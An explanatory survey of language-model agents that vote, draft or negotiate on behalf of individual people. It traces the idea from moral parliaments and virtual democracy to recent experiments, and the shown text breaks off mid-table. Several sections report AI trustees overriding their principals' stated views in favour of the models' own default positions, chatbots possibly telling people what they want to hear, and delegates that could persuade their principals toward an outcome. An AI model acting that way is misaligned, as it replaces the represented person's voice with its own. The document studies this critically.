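# Language-model agents as delegates for individual people in collective decisions

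## What a simulated delegate is and where the idea comes from

A simulated delegate is a language-model agent that takes part in a collective decision on behalf of one person, its principal. The case for such agents starts from people's limited time and attention. When Madrid let its citizens vote electronically on renovating one of its main squares, only 8% of eligible voters took part. Grandi (2018) used that figure in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* to argue that every citizen should have a software agent to debate and vote on their behalf.

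Suppose a town must decide whether to close its high street to cars, and a nurse who works nights cannot come to the meetings. She has told an agent that she drives to work after the last bus and would like the street quieter in the daytime. The agent could do three jobs for her. It could predict her vote by ranking the council's options in the order she would choose. It could draft a proposal she could accept, such as a closure that ends at eight in the evening. Or it could speak and bargain for her with other residents' agents, giving up some parking in return for evening car access.

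The jobs get harder in that order. In a vote, the council has already written the options, and anyone can later ask the nurse which one she prefers. In a draft, the agent has to write sentences she never said. In a negotiation, it also has to judge how much parking she would trade for the evening hours, which she may never have considered.

Fidelity is how closely a delegate's statements and choices match those its principal would make. The decision mechanism is the rule or process that turns the participants' statements and votes into one outcome. A simulated parliament is a body in which delegates hold every seat.

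### Mediators and simulated respondents

A simulated delegate is easy to confuse with an AI mediator, which helps people who are present reach a common text without standing in for any of them. The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested with 5,734 participants (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

The machine works with groups of up to five people. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then writes a batch of candidate group statements, for instance 32. A second model uses each member's opinion to estimate how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system turns these estimates into a predicted ranking for each member and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a ranked-choice voting rule. It then shows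 the group the top statements. The members rank these statements and write critiques of the winner. The machine writes revised statements, and the members rank again. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often converged afterwards.

The Habermas Machine does part of a delegate's job, since it predicts how each person would vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay on the machine, describes this step as a simulated election and reports that it did more than any other part to produce statements the groups endorsed. The predictions came from a model based on Chinchilla, a language model already dated by 2024. It still beat a large general-purpose model at the task because the researchers had trained it on people's actual preferences between statements. If the predictions counted as the votes of absent people,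 the system would be a delegate. It is a mediator because the predictions only determine which drafts people see, and the people then vote themselves.

A simulated survey respondent stands in for people, but its answers bind nobody. Researchers ask a model to reply as a certain person or kind of person would, in order to test a hypothesis or see how people might react to a policy. A digital twin is a model that has rich data about one real individual and answers new questions as that individual would. The same digital twin could serve as a survey respondent or as a delegate, but a wrong answer in a survey adds a little error to an estimate, while a wrong vote deprives a particular person of their say.

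In *HABERMOLT*, a report on a public platform where agents deliberate for their users, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) distinguish mediation, simulation and delegation by what the human can do. Mediation keeps people involved, so it can include only those who have time to read and write. Simulation removes that limit, but the simulated people cannot see or correct the words attributed to them. Delegation, as they define it, requires that the agent act while the person it represents is away, and that this person can later inspect and change what it said.

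### The moral parliament

One ancestor of the simulated parliament is a proposal in which delegates represent moral theories instead of people. It comes from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, which concerns how someone should act when they do not know which moral theory is correct. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns to it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

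Bostrom's example is a person who gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism, the view that people should aim for the greatest sum of happiness, and 90% to moral egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interest. Under plain majority rule, the egoist delegates would win every vote and have no reason to negotiate. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option with 10% of the votes had a 10% chance of winning. The utilitarian delegates can then give way on matters they care little about in exchange for getting their way on one they consider vital. The person ends up living selfishly while donating part of their income to research on existential risks. Unknown to the delegates, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so an option with few votes can't win by chance.

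Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, date the idea to 2006 and set it out more formally. In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence (degree of belief) in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. If she follows her most probable theory, she eats the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which she is 50% sure is permissible.

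In a parliament of 100, the four theories get 40, 30, 10 and 20 seats. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pie and ten firmly oppose the linguine. No delegate strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think it is the most likely result, even though it is permissible only under theories that hold 30% of the seats.

A rival method would score every option by how much is at stake under each theory, and weight the scores by credence in that theory. Newberry and Ord object that an extreme theory can then have too much influence. For example, a view on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human could dominate Kira's choices even if she thought it almost certainly false. In the parliament, a theory's number of seats depends only on credence, not on the stakes.

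Like other voting bodies, the parliament can make inconsistent choices. Suppose three equal blocs of delegates rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the parliament's choices form a cycle. Settling all of life's decisions in one session would avoid the inconsistency, but nobody could work out the result. The bargaining rules are also vague. Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) objects that it is too underspecified for anyone to say how it would behave, and uses formal bargaining theory instead.

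*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) discusses an automated version as a way to steer a powerful AI system. The system would simulate a group of stakeholders with different values, let them deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then act on the outcome. In the paper's example, utilitarianism gets 40% of the delegates, Kantianism 30% and virtue ethics 30%. The utilitarians might want to replace humanity with happier digital minds. The Kantians would refuse, but would not much care whether humans live well. The two groups could agree to keep humans and maximise human wellbeing.

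The proposal refers to stakeholders, but the seats in the example belong to theories, which affects how to allot them. Stakeholders can be counted, but a theory's share of the seats depends on how likely someone thinks it is to be true, and people will disagree about that as much as they disagree about morality.

### Software that votes for citizens

The other source of the idea is virtual democracy, in which a program learns a model of each person's preferences from their choices, predicts what each would prefer when a new decision comes up, and feeds the predictions into a voting rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied this approach to dilemmas for self-driving cars, using data from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. However, *Proportional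 Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which also used Moral Machine data, notes that each respondent had made only 13 comparisons, too few to model any one of them accurately.

Work on kidney exchange usually counts as virtual democracy too, but it gave nobody a delegate. In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their willing donors swap donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people to compare eight fictional patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and history of skin cancer. The researchers pooled the answers to estimate one score p for each type of patient, where the probability that a respondent would choose type i over type j is p_i / (p_i + p_j).

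Their algorithm first maximises the number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties. In simulations, it still matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured, while the standard algorithm matched every type about 62% of the time. Respondents' answers were averaged, so someone who thought age irrelevant had no separate vote.

A 2019 food-rescue project, *WeBuildAI*, came much closer to delegation. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations that feed people. They built 23 personal models for staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and a program inferred how much weight each person put on factors such as travel time, poverty and past donations.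 Many participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand.

For every new donation, each model ranks all the eligible organisations. The Borda rule then gives the organisation in place k on each list m − k points, where m is the number of organisations, and adds up the points. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve and decides. On 1,760 past donations, the models' first choices spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and 100 when one recipient gets everything, was 42 for the models and 68 for the dispatchers. The median trip was also slightly shorter. This was a replay of old records, so it cannot show how donors and drivers would have reacted.

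These systems do only the first of the three jobs. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), which uses language models to write new proposals for a group, points out that virtual democracy predicts preferences over a fixed set of alternatives and never adds to that set.

Other proposals were more ambitious, and for a long time nobody built them. Grandi imagined "voting avatars" that follow debates, consult other avatars, and vote on a daily agenda for their owners. César Hidalgo's augmented democracy starts from the complaint that parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes half of one bundle and half of another has to accept one of them whole. Bundles exist because people lack the time to judge every policy separately. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) describes a version in which each citizen could train a personal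 software agent as a representative, and the agent would consider each policy separately.

Their own experiment was quite different from that. They fine-tuned six language models of the time, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on policy choices that half of the 267 volunteers had made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, sex, education and political leaning. No model in this test had learned from the earlier choices of the person whose choices it was predicting.

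*Constituency-sized AI congress?* (Helm-Burger, 2024), a short forum post, combines the two lines of thought. It proposes giving every member of a constituency a debate agent trained on that member's preferences and values. The agents would argue very quickly until they found the best available compromises, and the constituents would vote on the results. One reader replied that such complex negotiations would make it hard for people to audit their own representatives. Helm-Burger agreed that this was tricky and suggested that people could tell their agents to be blunter and less strategic.

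### When the seats belong to people

The delegates in Kira's parliament represent moral theories. If the utilitarian delegates give away too much, a philosopher may say that the simulation got utilitarianism wrong, but no one has lost a vote. When a delegate represents a person, that person can object to how they are represented, and the objection carries special weight because the views at issue are their own.

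Some of the philosophers' assumptions fail when the delegate is a software agent acting for a real person. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their delegates believe in a lottery that never takes place, though they admit that members of a real parliament would eventually see through it. They can also stipulate that delegates aren't tempted to misstate their preferences. A designer could perhaps deceive a software agent about the voting rule, but its principal would still learn how decisions actually turned out and could instruct the agent accordingly.

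The allocation of seats also needs a new justification when delegates represent different people. Kira could allocate seats by her own credences because the parliament was hers alone. The food-rescue participants did not want equal shares, the obvious starting point for a group. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, reasoning that the staff knew the whole operation. One volunteer worried that others had put less thought into their models than she had, and was glad that a human made the final decision. Political theorists disagree about whether a body of delegates could have authority without a human making that decision.

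Objections can also change what the delegate is supposed to copy. In Grandi's story, a citizen called Sylvia finds that her avatar is set to vote against visas for refugees from Mars, because she had looked at some dubious sources out of curiosity. She corrects it in a five-minute conversation, which also helps her work out what she thinks. Similarly, a volunteer in the food-rescue study who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones decided, while writing a scoring rule, that size should not matter.

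Lee and colleagues showed the director of a shelter and food pantry two models of himself and how often each had agreed with him on 50 new comparisons. The model that had learned from his answers agreed with him 90% of the time, and the one he had written by hand agreed 76% of the time. He chose the one he had written because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust the answers he had given case by case.

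## Deciding what the delegate should be faithful to

The shelter director had to choose between a model that matched his answers and one that matched his principles. Anyone who builds a delegate faces a similar choice with more options. The nurse in the high-street example has told her agent that she drives to work after the last bus. The hospital has since moved her to day shifts, so she might say something different if asked today. She might change her mind again after reading the council's traffic study and talking to her neighbours. The closure may also help or harm her sleep, health and income, whatever she thinks of it.

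A delegate could follow what the person it represents has said, what she would say today, what she would say after learning and reflecting, or what is good for her. Anyone can check what she has said by reading the record, and what she would say today by asking her. To find out what she would say after learning and reflecting, someone has to give her the information and the time. There may be no test of what is good for her that everyone accepts.

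### Instructions and judgement

Political theorists have long argued about human representatives in similar terms. An instructed delegate does what the principal has said or would say now, while a trustee uses their own judgement of what is good for the principal.

The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 when he had just won a seat in Parliament and a colleague had endorsed binding instructions from voters. Burke replied that a member should give great weight to his constituents' wishes but owes them his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He said the voters' will should prevail if government were a matter of will, but he thought it a matter of reason. He objected that instructions settle a question before it is discussed, and that the people who decide may be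 three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

This argument applies to any delegate that deliberates. Suppose another resident's delegate mentions that the hospital is about to start a late bus. An instructed delegate for the nurse must ignore this or guess what she would think of it. The three hundred miles matter less than they did, because the delegate can message her.

Burke also argued that Parliament is an assembly of one nation, so a member should put the general good above a local interest. That would allow the nurse's representative to vote against her for the sake of the town, which is different from voting against her wishes for her own sake. Pitkin observed in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that Burke saw interests as objective and not attached to particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* notes that theorists still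 disagree about whether a constituent's best interests are their expressed preferences or something an outside standard can identify. According to the encyclopedia, Pitkin advised against trying to reconcile the contradictory demands on representatives.

Burke's voters could vote him out. According to an editor's introduction to his speech, he was probably right on the issues where he defied them, but by 1780 they were so discontented that he saw he could not win and withdrew. A principal can also dismiss a software trustee, but only after noticing what it did, which is harder when it votes on dozens of small questions a month.

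### Extrapolating one person's wishes

At the far end of the scale, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The proposal concerns humanity's combined wishes, but Yudkowsky introduces it with an example about one man, which applies directly to a delegate.

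Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him.

Most cases are less clear, and Yudkowsky describes them with three rough measures. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would not want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't. The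 nurse's reaction to news of a late bus is a short-distance extrapolation. The opinion she would have of the closure after a year of reading about town planning is at least medium-distance, probably with a lot of spread.

Yudkowsky did not think people should go far in acting on their predictions of what others would want. A friend helping Fred should do only what Fred would readily agree to, because humans predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky allowed that different precautions might suit a superintelligence. A delegate built on a language model is more like the friend, at least as long as its predictions are unreliable.

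Two of the precautions for the superintelligence are still useful for an ordinary delegate. The further the system extrapolates, the less weight its conclusion should have as a reason to act, though a distant extrapolation can still justify a warning. When the spread and muddle are too great, the system should leave the matter open and call a programmer rather than guess. In the same situation, a delegate could abstain and call its principal.

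The reflective opinion may also not exist at all. *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that people should value what an idealised version of them would value. It finds problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity in this view, and concludes that idealised values are ill-suited to serve as a privileged and authoritative standard. For a delegate, indeterminacy is the most practical problem. The nurse might come to favour the closure if she talked to a cyclist first and oppose it if she talked to a shopkeeper first, and nothing about her today makes either one her real opinion.

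*Constructive Alignment* (2026) avoids some of this by fixing a date. It defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person's preferences at some later time T support what actually happened. This standard is more definite, but the result depends on the choice of T. The AI system may also have partly shaped the person's preferences by then, so the criterion alone would give a good score to a delegate that had persuaded its principal to favor the outcome.

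### An experiment with trustee prompts

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two kinds of representative. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on 15 policies on behalf of each person. Ten of the policies were contested, including a higher minimum wage, universal healthcare and more immigration. The other five concerned school vaccination, genetically modified food, fluoride in water, tariffs and carbon emissions, on which the researchers judged that experts largely agree. Every policy also appeared in a reversed wording.

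The researchers first asked each model, without telling it about any person, whether it would support the policy and whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. The answers gave the model's default position. For the instructed delegate, they supplied a biography and asked how that person would vote. For the trustee, they asked the model to score from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare if the policy passed and if it failed. A formula then turned the scores into a vote.

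One formula uses a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome, and a weight a between 0 and 1:

U = a · short + (1 − a) · long

The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. Suppose the high-street closure would score 30 for the nurse in the short term and 70 in the long term, while keeping the street open would score 60 and 50. Then

U(yes) = 30a + 70(1 − a) = 70 − 40a

U(no) = 60a + 50(1 − a) = 50 + 10a

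The two options score the same when 20 = 50a, so the vote flips at a = 0.4, where both score 54. For the same nurse, the trustee votes to close the street if a = 0.3 and to keep it open if a = 0.5.

The other formula uses scores for six consecutive five-year periods and discounts the later ones:

U = u₀ + b·u₁ + b²·u₂ + b³·u₃ + b⁴·u₄ + b⁵·u₅

A high b favours the long term, unlike a high a in the first formula. Suppose a yes vote would leave the nurse 30 points worse off in the first five years and 10 points better off in each later period. With b = 1, the later gains add up to 50 and the trustee votes yes. With b = 0.5, they add up to just under 10 and it votes no.

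On contested policies, weighting the long term heavily moved the votes towards the models' default positions, which were mostly liberal. The table gives the percentage of votes that matched the default.

| Contested policies | Instructed delegate | Trustee weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |
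| Republican profiles | 19 | 62 |
| Independent profiles | 78 | 81 |
| Democratic profiles | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On the policies with expert consensus, trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini's trustee votes, however, agreed with the experts slightly less on average, because its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording.

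Republican profiles moved most, and they also had the most room to move, since their instructed delegates had rarely agreed with the default.

Fulay and colleagues attribute the shift on contested policies to bias, arguing that a model relies on its own opinions when asked what is best for someone. That is probably a large part of it, but the prompts allow another explanation. In one example, Margaret Thompson is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. Her instructed delegate voted against a state pension for everyone over 65, citing her belief in self-reliance. Her trustee scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it, so it would vote yes at any value of a, and foresight has little to do with the result. The trustee prompts asked what she would gain, but she objected to the pension on principle.

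A trustee of this kind ignores a person's convictions about what is fair to others unless acting on them benefits that person. This could explain why low-income profiles moved so far on policies that would pay them money. It doesn't explain the immigration results well, because the models rated an increase as good for nearly every profile, including most of the Republicans. Political bias in the models seems a better explanation for those results.

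Part of the shift may also come from a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. For every profile, Claude Haiku's trustees supported a universal pension. For 72% of profiles, they also supported the reversed statement, that people should earn pensions individually and the government should not provide them universally. The immigration result does not have this problem, because the trustees also mostly rejected the proposal to limit or reduce immigration.

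The improvement on expert questions is also hard to interpret. The models' default positions already matched the experts' in 39 of 40 cases, so a move towards the experts was nearly always a move towards the default too. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a trustee that uses good evidence from one that repeats its model's opinions when those happen to be right.

By late 2026 all four models are well out of date. More importantly, GPT-4o invented the voters, and the models then estimated both their opinions and their interests. The experiment is good evidence of how trustee prompts affected these models' votes, but it cannot show what real people would conclude on reflection, because no real person was asked to consider the arguments. Fulay and colleagues call for tests with human subjects.

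### Reflection in real people

Researchers can compare a model's extrapolations with the results of a deliberative poll. The organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss it and question experts, and survey them again. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the material and 59.2% after a three-day session.

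*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) simulated the panel with six recent models, including two versions of GPT-6. The 498 agents, built from real respondents' records in the first survey, read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. Before reading anything, between 29% and 89% of the agents favoured resuming construction, depending on the model. After the debates, the range was 31% to 49%, so all six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real result. The models could state the real outcome when asked directly, and giving the plant a fictional name did not bring the simulation meaningfully closer to the real panel.

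Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating what a person would become alone in a padded cell, because people form their opinions among others. Jang and colleagues also tested isolated agents, which saw only their own earlier statements. These agents ended within nine percentage points of the agents that debated, which suggests that hearing from others made little difference to the overall result.

The agents knew only five facts about each respondent (age, sex, province, occupation and party), and a few short texts replaced three days of discussion. A delegate that could draw on a long interview might do better. The researchers could also compare only group totals, because the organisers had not released individual answers from the later surveys. Still, this is the closest available test of whether current models can predict what informed people will think, and the models failed to predict even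 the group average.

Predicting an individual is even harder. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of real online deliberations, found that participants' opinions changed places relative to one another rather than simply shifting together. A delegate that learned the average effect of information and added it to everyone's opinion would therefore mispredict many individuals, even if it got the average right.

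The alternative to predicting a person's informed opinion is to inform the person and then ask. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six chatbots or, as a control, chatted about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said theirs had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The travel conversations had no such effect.

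The chatbot results only partly resembled those of the polls. In the polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed and the overall spread of opinion shrank. After the chatbot conversations, the gap stayed about the same and the spread grew slightly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a stranger with opposing views would, though they did not test this. A ten-minute chatbot conversation is a cheap way to get a somewhat better informed answer from a real person, but it doesn't include discussion with other people.

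Pointing out contradictions in a person's views can turn into persuasion. *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay on AI and democratic institutions, imagines an adviser that does this, for example with a voter who wants both lower taxes and better public services. The essay raises the question of where helping a voter face a contradiction ends and persuading them of something new begins, but it offers no clear answer.

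Fell (2026) saw both things happen in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*. Twelve people in Britain helped to design GPT-5 agents that would answer questions about household energy on their behalf. One man had opposed automatic control of his appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he realised that he objected only to control by a third party and would be happy to manage his usage with smart controls himself. In Yudkowsky's terms, this was a short-distance extrapolation, which the man confirmed immediately.

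Other participants preferred the agent's answer to their own, partly because it was more concise. Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when Fell put new questions to people and agents separately, some participants agreed fully with their agents and others almost never did. On a proposal to slow electric-car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever the two disagreed, the agent was in favour and the person against. Fell argues that taking part in the design can itself produce too much trust. A principal's approval is therefore weak evidence of fidelity if they give it just after reading the delegate's well-written reasons.

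### Choosing in practice

A delegate that follows what a person has said is easy to audit, but old statements go out of date, and the delegate can apply them to cases the person never had in mind. One of Fell's participants opposed cheaper energy tariffs for struggling households, and the agent's description then included this view. When a new proposal involved such a tariff, the agent opposed it, but the participant was neutral.

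For ordinary votes, the best target is what the person would say today. Others can test the delegate by asking the person, whose complaint is enough to prove it wrong. The drawback is that the delegate copies the person's mistakes, so Fred gets the empty box. It also has to copy indecision, which means sometimes abstaining. Some of Fell's participants had no preference on some questions, but their agents always chose a side.

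A principal's opinion after reflection is worth pursuing when a single fact would probably change their answer and they can confirm the new one. If the nurse's delegate learns about the late bus, it should tell her and ask again. The evidence from South Korea does not support letting the delegate infer her informed opinion on its own and vote accordingly.

A trustee is easiest to justify when the principal has asked for one and the interest it serves is narrow enough to measure, as financial return might be for the investors in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025). On contested public questions, its serious defect is that the principal's objections, the simplest way to catch errors, no longer reveal them. A trustee is allowed to overrule the nurse's opinion, so her objection to a vote doesn't show that the vote was wrong.

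People can also choose what their delegate should follow. All of Fell's participants at first wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with permission, though some could imagine giving it more freedom as it earned their trust. Fulay and colleagues say that designers should tell users explicitly about any move towards trusteeship. Asking people to set a value for *a* would not achieve this, since hardly anyone could say why they preferred 0.3 to 0.5. It would be better to show the nurse how she would probably vote now, how her delegate recommends voting, and which fact or value accounts for the difference. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge uses the term "deliberative accountability" for a relationship in which representative and constituent question each other in this way.

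Such exchanges take up some of the time that the delegate was supposed to save, and many people will not reply. The rule for what the delegate does when someone doesn't reply may then decide more votes than people's own choices do. The safest rule is to cast the vote the person would most likely cast today, and to abstain if the delegate can't tell. If the delegate acted as a trustee whenever someone didn't reply, the model's default position could replace the opinions of people who never agreed to that. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, this would have happened most often to Republicans.

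## Learning a person's views and building the delegate

To vote as the nurse would today, a delegate has to predict her answer from things she said or did earlier. A builder can interview her, ask her to rate proposals and explain the ratings, show her pairs of options and ask which she prefers, or use existing records. The builder then decides how much of this material to use, what form to put it in, and whether to retrain the model on it or just include it in the prompt.

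### Interviews and ratings

Language models have made interviews cheaper. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the fee for a professional interviewer at about $150 for half an hour and the fee for an AI interviewer at about $20. They had 139 homeowners talk about windows and doors with an AI that asked follow-up questions, while another 154 answered a fixed list of questions aloud. They then built a digital twin of each person to predict how that person would react to six real pieces of marketing.

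Both sets of twins made more accurate predictions than twins given only demographic facts. The follow-up questions made the conversations longer and richer, but did not make the predictions more accurate. Adding the person's response to one similar task improved predictions of their ratings.

Interviews helped even less with predicting moral choices. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour on ten psychological themes. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas that had no correct answer. GPT-5 scored 40.0% when predicting their answers from the full transcripts and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%.

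Another model then examined 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The follow-up questions did raise GPT-5's accuracy at guessing people's Myers-Briggs personality types, from 33% to 54%. But the participants' descriptions of their characters revealed little about what they would do in a particular case. The sample was small, though large enough to make a gain of more than about three percentage points in predicting choices unlikely.

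Su and colleagues suggest asking about short scenarios that resemble the decisions ahead, and about past behaviour instead of ideals. The nurse's interviewer might ask what she did the last time roadworks closed the high street. This suggestion is still a guess. Four of the researchers' fixed questions already did this to some extent, for instance by asking about a forced compromise, but they did not improve the predictions.

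Ratings with reasons are more directly relevant to the decision. Fell had participants respond to an energy proposal, compare their answer with their agent's, and explain what the agent had missed. A model then used each explanation to revise the agent's description of that participant. The reasons can also show which other proposals an answer applies to. People who opposed slower car charging worried about needing the car urgently, but the interviews had not covered charging, so their agents relied on "core values" and the benefits to the electricity grid.

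Someone building a delegate needs to know how the person rates a proposal as well as why. One participant opposed a proposal because a sick child might be left in the cold. The participant's agent also wanted safeguards, but it supported the proposal.

### Choices between pairs of policies

Choosing between two policies takes a few seconds and makes a person prioritise, whereas someone who rates policies one at a time can approve of all of them. Gudiño and colleagues used 8,719 such choices in their Brazilian experiment, about 33 from each of the 267 volunteers. The list had 67 policies. Sixty came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and seven from that of another candidate, Ciro Gomes.

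A typical training example described a young, left-leaning male graduate in Rio de Janeiro and recorded whether he preferred curbing tax evasion or expanding privatisation. Every example also appeared with the two options in reverse order, because language models tend to favour an option in a certain position. The researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones.

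Llama 2 correctly predicted 76.7% of the choices of volunteers it had not seen, compared with 70.4% for GPT-3.5, 69.4% for Mistral and 69.3% for Falcon. Guessing would get 50%, and BERT, an older and smaller language model, got 51%.

The researchers compared the six models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that liberal volunteers always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They compared each model with the rule separately for liberals and conservatives, and for choices of Lula's policies and of Bolsonaro's. The models did better than the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. When liberals chose one of Lula's policies, every model was right at least 80% of the time, against 71% for the rule. When liberals chose one of Bolsonaro's policies, three of the six models did worse than the rule. The rule could not make a prediction when both policies came from the same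 programme, and in those cases the models were right between 65% and 77% of the time.

These figures don't measure how much the models learned about individuals. If 80% of volunteers preferred curbing tax evasion to privatisation, a model could score 80% on that pair by predicting the popular answer for everyone. Gudiño and colleagues did not compare the models with a rule that always picks the more popular policy. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than non-graduates, even after the researchers balanced the training data.

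The aggregate result was stronger. The researchers measured each policy's support by its win rate, the share of its appearances in which volunteers chose it:

W_i = (times volunteers chose policy i) / (times policy i appeared in a pair)

The researchers calculated the win rates from a small sample and compared them with those from all 267 volunteers, using R², which is 100% when one set of figures perfectly predicts the other. A 5% sample is about 13 people, so each policy appears in only about 13 of their choices. Win rates from this sample alone gave an R² of about 30%. Adding a fine-tuned model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised R² to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

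The predictions can improve a group estimate because many individual errors cancel out, so this result does not mean each volunteer had a faithful delegate. In another test, GPT-3.5 also received some of each volunteer's own choices and predicted the rest. This is much closer to what a delegate does, and it improved the group estimate further, but the researchers did not report how accurate the predictions were for individuals. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), the doctoral thesis of the experiment's first author, gives the same results for these old models.

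### Existing records, and how much to use

Gudiño-Rosero's thesis also describes agents for members of the Swiss parliament, built from speeches, votes and documents dating from 2003 to 2023. A language model organises each member's record into knowledge graphs, networks that link policies, decisions, the people affected and the source documents. The agent looks up the relevant part when a question arises. This stored memory keeps the prompt short and lets a reader trace a claim to its source. However, a parliamentary vote may reflect party discipline as much as conviction, and hardly any private citizen has a record of speeches and votes. The HABERMOLT agents also keep a memory, but theirs is based on interviews with their users.

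Many people have answered surveys, though. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. They compared 60 ways of building a twin, using every combination of three models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3), five amounts of information, two ways of presenting it, and the presence or absence of step-by-step reasoning before each answer.

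The smallest twins had 38 demographic facts. The others also had a quarter, half, three quarters or all of 728 further survey answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann added the most revealing questions first, ranking them by normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i / log₂ k

Here k is the number of possible answers and p_i is the share of people who gave answer i. H is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly spread.

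The two main scores were accuracy and the correlation r. Accuracy gives partial credit on scales, so predicting 6 for a person who answered 5 on a seven-point scale earns 0.833. The correlation shows whether people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers. If every twin gave the average answer, accuracy could be high, but r would be zero. The table shows results for twins that received the raw questions and answers and reasoned before replying.

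| Facts and answers about the person | Gemma 4 accuracy | Gemma 4 r | Qwen 3 accuracy | Qwen 3 r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
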